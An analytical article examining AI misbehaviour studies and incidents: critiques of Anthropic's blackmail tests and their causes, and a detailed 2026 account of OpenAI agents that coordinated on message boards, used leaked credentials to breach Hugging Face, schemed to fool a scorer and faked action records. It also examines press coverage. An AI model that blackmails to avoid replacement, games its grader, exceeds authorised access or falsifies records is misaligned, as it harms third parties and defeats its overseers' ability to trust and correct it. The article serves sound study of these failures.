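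In the blackmail tests, the prompt steers the model much as Nim's trainers cued his signs. Summerfield and colleagues point out that Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the model was under strong pressure and lacked alternatives. They argue that such a test shows a model can behave harmfully, but reveals little about its *propensity*, the tendency to do so without being steered. They also criticise many studies for lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming, so that a model which follows one of two conflicting instructions can appear to be scheming.

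They suggest removing the threatening elements from the scenario. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between them, yet the conflict has the same form as in some shutdown experiments. This control would be informative and easy to run. It fits the blackmail test less well, because nobody instructed the model to blackmail anyone, and some versions of the test explicitly forbade it.

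Another objection is that a language model can play many parts. An audience that sees an actor convincingly threaten people while playing a gangster learns little about how the actor treats people offstage. Summerfield and colleagues therefore doubt Anthropic's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They also criticise an earlier Anthropic study for using "pretending" and related forms 137 times, since it is unclear what pretence means for a system without a single identity of its own.

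The choice of words can change the meaning of a result. Anthropic compared runs in which Claude *stated* that the situation was real with runs in which it stated that it was a test. VentureBeat wrote that Claude *believed* it was being evaluated, which the data do not establish. Summerfield and colleagues accept that some mental terms can reasonably describe behaviour, but want evidence for what the terms imply. For instance, researchers who call a false statement deception should show that the model kept an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone.

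Calling an email "blackmail" requires less of this evidence, because a threat can be truthful. Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat of harmful disclosure, and a reader can find both in the text. The email alone does not support the further claim that "it wanted to live".

### Replies to the comparison

The ape analogy works better for propensity than for ability. Terrace's records cast doubt on whether Nim could form sentences, while nobody disputes that Claude can write a competent threat. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that the analogy fails in one respect, because AI systems are improving quickly and chimpanzees were not.

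Their complaint about anecdotes does not fit the June study well either. Anthropic ran 100 samples for each charted rate, compared versions with and without a motive, and released its code. These methods are closer to Terrace's than to the Gardners'. But the researchers had designed the scene to produce misconduct, so repeated runs show how models respond to it, not how often similar situations will arise in offices.

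Obedience to the prompt also doesn't fully explain the results. It accounts for a model that acts ruthlessly when told to achieve its goal at any cost, but it explains less well why a model would break a rule against using personal affairs as leverage, or resist being replaced by a successor with the same goal. A defender of the objection could answer that the prompt as a whole still reads like the setup for a thriller, despite its individual rules.

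Even if that is right, role-play may offer little protection. The Next Web (2026) argues that the behaviour does the same harm if the model was only playing an evil AI. An agent with a working email account would send the same message in either case. The role-play explanation is more useful for predicting the behaviour. If a model blackmails people because a prompt resembles fiction, developers should look for ordinary prompts that also resemble fiction.

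When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no such misconduct in a real deployment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, somewhat similar incident in which an agent running on OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, apparently to make him change his mind. As with the Moltbook posts, the owner's instructions would be important evidence about how much of this came from the agent.

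### Headlines about a fictional engineer

The press reports were usually more accurate than their headlines. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) doesn't mention in its headline that the scenario was fictional, but the first line of its summary calls it a "fictional test". The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reads like a general rule. The article explains that Claude had only two choices, and that it preferred ethical ones when it had more.

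Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* named the wrong victims, since the engineer worked for the invented company, not Anthropic, though the article said the company was fictional. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) referred to an ability, a more defensible claim, and described the emails as fictional. At least one headline, IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*, mentioned the test setting.

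More errors appeared in June. Dataconomy (2025) and Fortune (2025) both gave DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, but it was only the lowest of the few rates Anthropic had highlighted. iAfrica wrote that most models chose blackmail "despite having potential alternatives", although Anthropic had deliberately closed them off. NDTV reported that Claude had "blackmailed developers", without the word "fictional" to qualify it.

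In 2017, many outlets wrongly reported a panic at Facebook. The blackmail reported in 2025 occurred many times in Anthropic's tests, so a correction could not simply deny it. But someone who read only the headlines could still believe that a model had threatened a real engineer.

### What Anthropic thinks caused it

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's account of the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such conduct or lessons from other tasks that had generalised badly. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, so it had learned little about how to behave as an agent with an email account.

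On their account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what its original training text suggested an AI would do next, probably under the influence of science fiction. This makes the blackmail a specification error in the broad sense, since the safety data omitted an important situation. It is also goal-directed misbehaviour, because the omission allowed the model to work towards an unwanted outcome.

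Kutasov and colleagues tested parts of this explanation. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the unfamiliar character did not fully explain the misbehaviour. They also trained models on documents about Anthropic's intended values for Claude and stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. This result fits their explanation but does not prove it, because good examples can improve behaviour whatever caused the misbehaviour.

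Kutasov and colleagues created training scenarios close to the test, but these were separate from the fictional stories in the training data. The Next Web confused the two when it reported that the stories' characters faced the same kinds of scenarios as in the test. At first, about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptation in the scenarios lowered the average rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its values lowered it to about 3%.

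They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Because these conversations differ so much from the test, they are less likely to teach the model only how to pass it. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

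Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence because the model had trained on similar scenarios. Models from Opus 4.5 onwards had not trained on them, but the test was famous by then, and some may have learned about it from their training text. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by using models whose original training predated the study.

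A perfect score also covers only the situations in the test. Lynch and colleagues found that newer models from several developers, including Anthropic, still acted against instructions or helped with wrongdoing in other simulations. They caution that they were searching for failures and that their rates are rough.

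## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Hugging Face is a real company, unlike the invented one in Anthropic's blackmail tests. About 700 agents took part and left long written records of their reasoning, which OpenAI let three outside researchers read.

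The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into software. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions told agents to use only the named flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI ran the agents in closed environments and, to measure the models' full abilities, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

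### From a missing file to an attack

OpenAI's technical report traces the incident back to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent needed a file that it could not reach, so it left a note on an internal server that many agents used to install software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and the server became an improvised message board.

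OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. An alert the next day led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the server out. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance.

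METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the following week. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Late on 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

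The request for help read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". It is compressed English, though it looks like the secret code that journalists had warned about since 2017. "PHASEONE" comes from the name of the program under attack, and "no consumer" means that the program never used the faulty output, so the flaw could not reveal the flag. The letters "zz" put a message at the top of a list in reverse alphabetical order. Unlike Alice's lines in the Facebook transcript, these messages clearly affected their readers, who answered questions, exchanged files and divided up work.

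On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents got into the company's internal systems, and hundreds dropped other work to join in. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took private data and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

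Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about agents' activity inside its own systems, and announced this the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. The outside researchers made three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and both reports came out on 26 August.

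### Answers, or the rules for marking them?

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR judged that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

METR's case begins with the fact that, within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and inferred from it that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw. They used the word "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its flag. Many had also concluded that their tasks were impossible. If so, Hugging Face could hold no legitimate solutions to steal, but information about the scorer might still help them get a false solution past it.

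The agents attacked Hugging Face for help in deceiving a reader, but OpenAI had not included this check. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

METR also had AI systems label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
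|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the top two reasons, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. OpenAI and METR therefore disagree less about whether the agents wanted solutions than about how much that mattered. When limited to one main reason per agent, the labelling system chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and found the two reasons hard to tell apart, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution or a clue about the scoring.

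The sample also consists of agents that joined an attack already under way. The search for Hugging Face credentials had begun two days earlier, when an agent came across a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. That agent may have had different priorities from the hundreds that followed, some of which had no definite plan. An agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that even the logs of failed attempts "could have novel exploration".

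### What the investigators could read

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their first set of about 285 transcripts turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied more, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought. To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 board messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them.

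Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three people reviewing them could read. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that it once summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. This bias could make the agents look more innocent than they were. It is less likely to have made the model misreport a search for solutions as a search for the scorer's code, since both were ways to cheat.

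OpenAI chose the dates of the investigation, agreed on its questions, could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty passages of reasoning to be quoted verbatim. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of that.

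The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence by putting false records of actions in at least 96 transcripts, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. METR found no sign that the agents had falsified their reasoning, which they seem to have assumed the scorer would not read. Many wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scorer. One considered supplying a false record and added, "Our fake could be detailed enough." An agent that writes this is probably not disguising its reasons.

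Candid reasoning can still be incomplete or hard to interpret, as o3's chains of thought showed. METR marked some phrases it was unsure how to interpret. METR's conclusion about the agents' motive is stronger where their actions agree with what they wrote. By 10 July, before the attack began, most messages on the board concerned ways to fool the scorer. One leading coordinator had other agents look for a link between Hugging Face and the machines that ran ExploitGym. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, which would make sense if the attack was only a way to get a pass. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

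Researchers could test this more directly by giving agents impossible tasks in a closed test, with one file labelled as solutions and another as the scorer's code, and recording which file they open first. They could also tell half of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the aim was to pass, those agents should submit the flags they have and leave other people's systems alone. The investigators could not try either version on the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

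### Why it looks like a specification error

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, a persistent model and messages between agents. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

*(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs are impossible to break into as intended, but OpenAI counts only 22% of tasks as unsolved. Either the estimate is too high or models got correct answers to some of the impossible tasks by unintended means. In either case, OpenAI was asking many agents to do something they could not do honestly.

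Training had also rewarded dishonest answers. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from training and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent, but agents increasingly used it for serious purposes such as sharing data they should not have had.

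OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. The company thinks the message boards resulted from training with an official tool for communicating with other agents, which had taught the model that collaboration was useful. Agents with harder tasks or more room to reason were more likely to join the board. These findings are consistent with the agents acting on what they had learned in training.

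Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried to. A better-behaved model could have worked in the same environment without harming anyone. The reward and the impossible tasks come closer to explaining the attempt.

The written instructions fit this explanation less well, because they ruled out other approaches. The error lay mainly in a reward that had trained the model to treat such rules as obstacles. Clearer instructions might still have helped. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. Because the instructions and software changed together, the experiments do not show how much the instructions contributed.

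### Why it also looks like misbehaviour with a goal

The agents kept working towards a pass for days and changed their methods when something stopped them. When Hugging Face's systems rejected some of them as bots, they looked for workarounds. After OpenAI erased the first message board, others built a new one within two days. This is weaker evidence of a positive result on the blocking test than it seems, because the agents of 8 July were new runs, and the founder of the main board had no information about earlier ones. OpenAI says the research model had been in training while the first board existed, so the agents may have been repeating a learned habit rather than responding to the loss of the board.

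The agents also wrote as if they knew they were breaking the rules. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found frequent statements that the attack was not part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back on ethical grounds. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In all the transcripts, it found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of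 those agents did.

The word "cheating" doesn't fully describe the agents' goal, because at least some of them were working for the group's success. Some risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left or had already seen their flags, and one such agent wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score might take this risk if it had nothing to lose, but it would have no reason to help the others. METR found many agents sharing discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and saw none trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

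Many of the followers may have had no goal beyond fitting in. A new arrival on a busy board could take an assignment because every other agent there was doing so, and one wrote only that "Maybe we should join" a group already at work. Imitation explains such an agent's conduct about as well as a plan does. It explains the organisers' conduct less well, since they set objectives, assigned work towards them and dropped lines of work that failed.

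OpenAI's explanation is compatible with the charge of misbehaviour because it addresses why the agents acted as they did, not whether they acted badly. If training rewarded passing by any available route, it would tend to produce agents that look for any available route, including one through another company's systems. Tracing the attack to the reward is therefore not very reassuring, since stronger evidence that training taught this tendency is also a stronger reason to expect it in other tasks.

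For the same reason, OpenAI's description of the attack as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events is too reassuring. An attack of this size was unusual, but by OpenAI's account the cheating had grown over several training runs and agents had been using message boards since May. Removing the impossible tasks and sealing off the server would make this evaluation safer without changing what the model had learned. OpenAI plans to improve containment and monitoring, and also to change training to discourage such behaviour.

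### "Rogue", "accidental" and "just completing a task"

The first reports were mostly restrained. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) called the attack a sign that capable models can pose serious security risks even in tests. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His remark does not address what the agents were trying to do.

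Fortune (2026) went further in a subheading of 29 July: "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had helped to reconstruct the attack and concluded from the traces in the company's systems that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later found some support for his view, such as an agent that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. But the subheading was wrong about what the agents knew. Their task in ExploitGym was to hack, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the permitted target. Fortune could not have read that reasoning, which METR published four weeks later, but it had no good basis for saying that the agents didn't know.

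"Accidental" has a similar problem. Willison (2026) filed the story on his blog under "accidental cyberattacks", and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* used the same adjective. The word fits OpenAI, which did not mean to attack anyone, but not its agents, which spent days deliberately getting deeper into Hugging Face's systems.

Akshat Bubna, the technology chief of the cloud company Modal, told Reuters about a "rogue agent" that had used a Modal customer's computing environment. "Rogue" conveys the rule-breaking that "accidental" leaves out, but it also suggests a single machine that had turned against its training, when hundreds of agents were doing things that training had rewarded. Hugging Face, which at first could see only its own side of events, had likewise made the incident sound smaller than it was by attributing the attack to "an autonomous AI agent".

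Reporters' explanations of the motive were less well supported. The Decoder wrote that the agents broke in "to steal solutions", which was OpenAI's account at the time and is still partly true. Some early sources had already become more cautious. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records an edit that replaced firm wording about an answer key with a reference to apparent connections. The Decoder put "motives" in quotation marks when it reported METR's call for systematic investigations of such incidents. METR writes freely of agents' excitement and altruism. Its evidence is that they wrote excited sentences and helped one another at some disadvantage to themselves, which does not show that they felt anything.

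When the two reports came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the company's failure to act on the warning signs. OpenAI had written, more gently, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' account is fair, since OpenAI's own chronology includes the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the evaluation continue.

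These few articles cannot represent all the coverage, but they reported a real event, unlike the stories of a panic at Facebook. When the July 2026 reports were wrong, they mostly understated how many agents took part and how much those agents wrote about breaking the rules.
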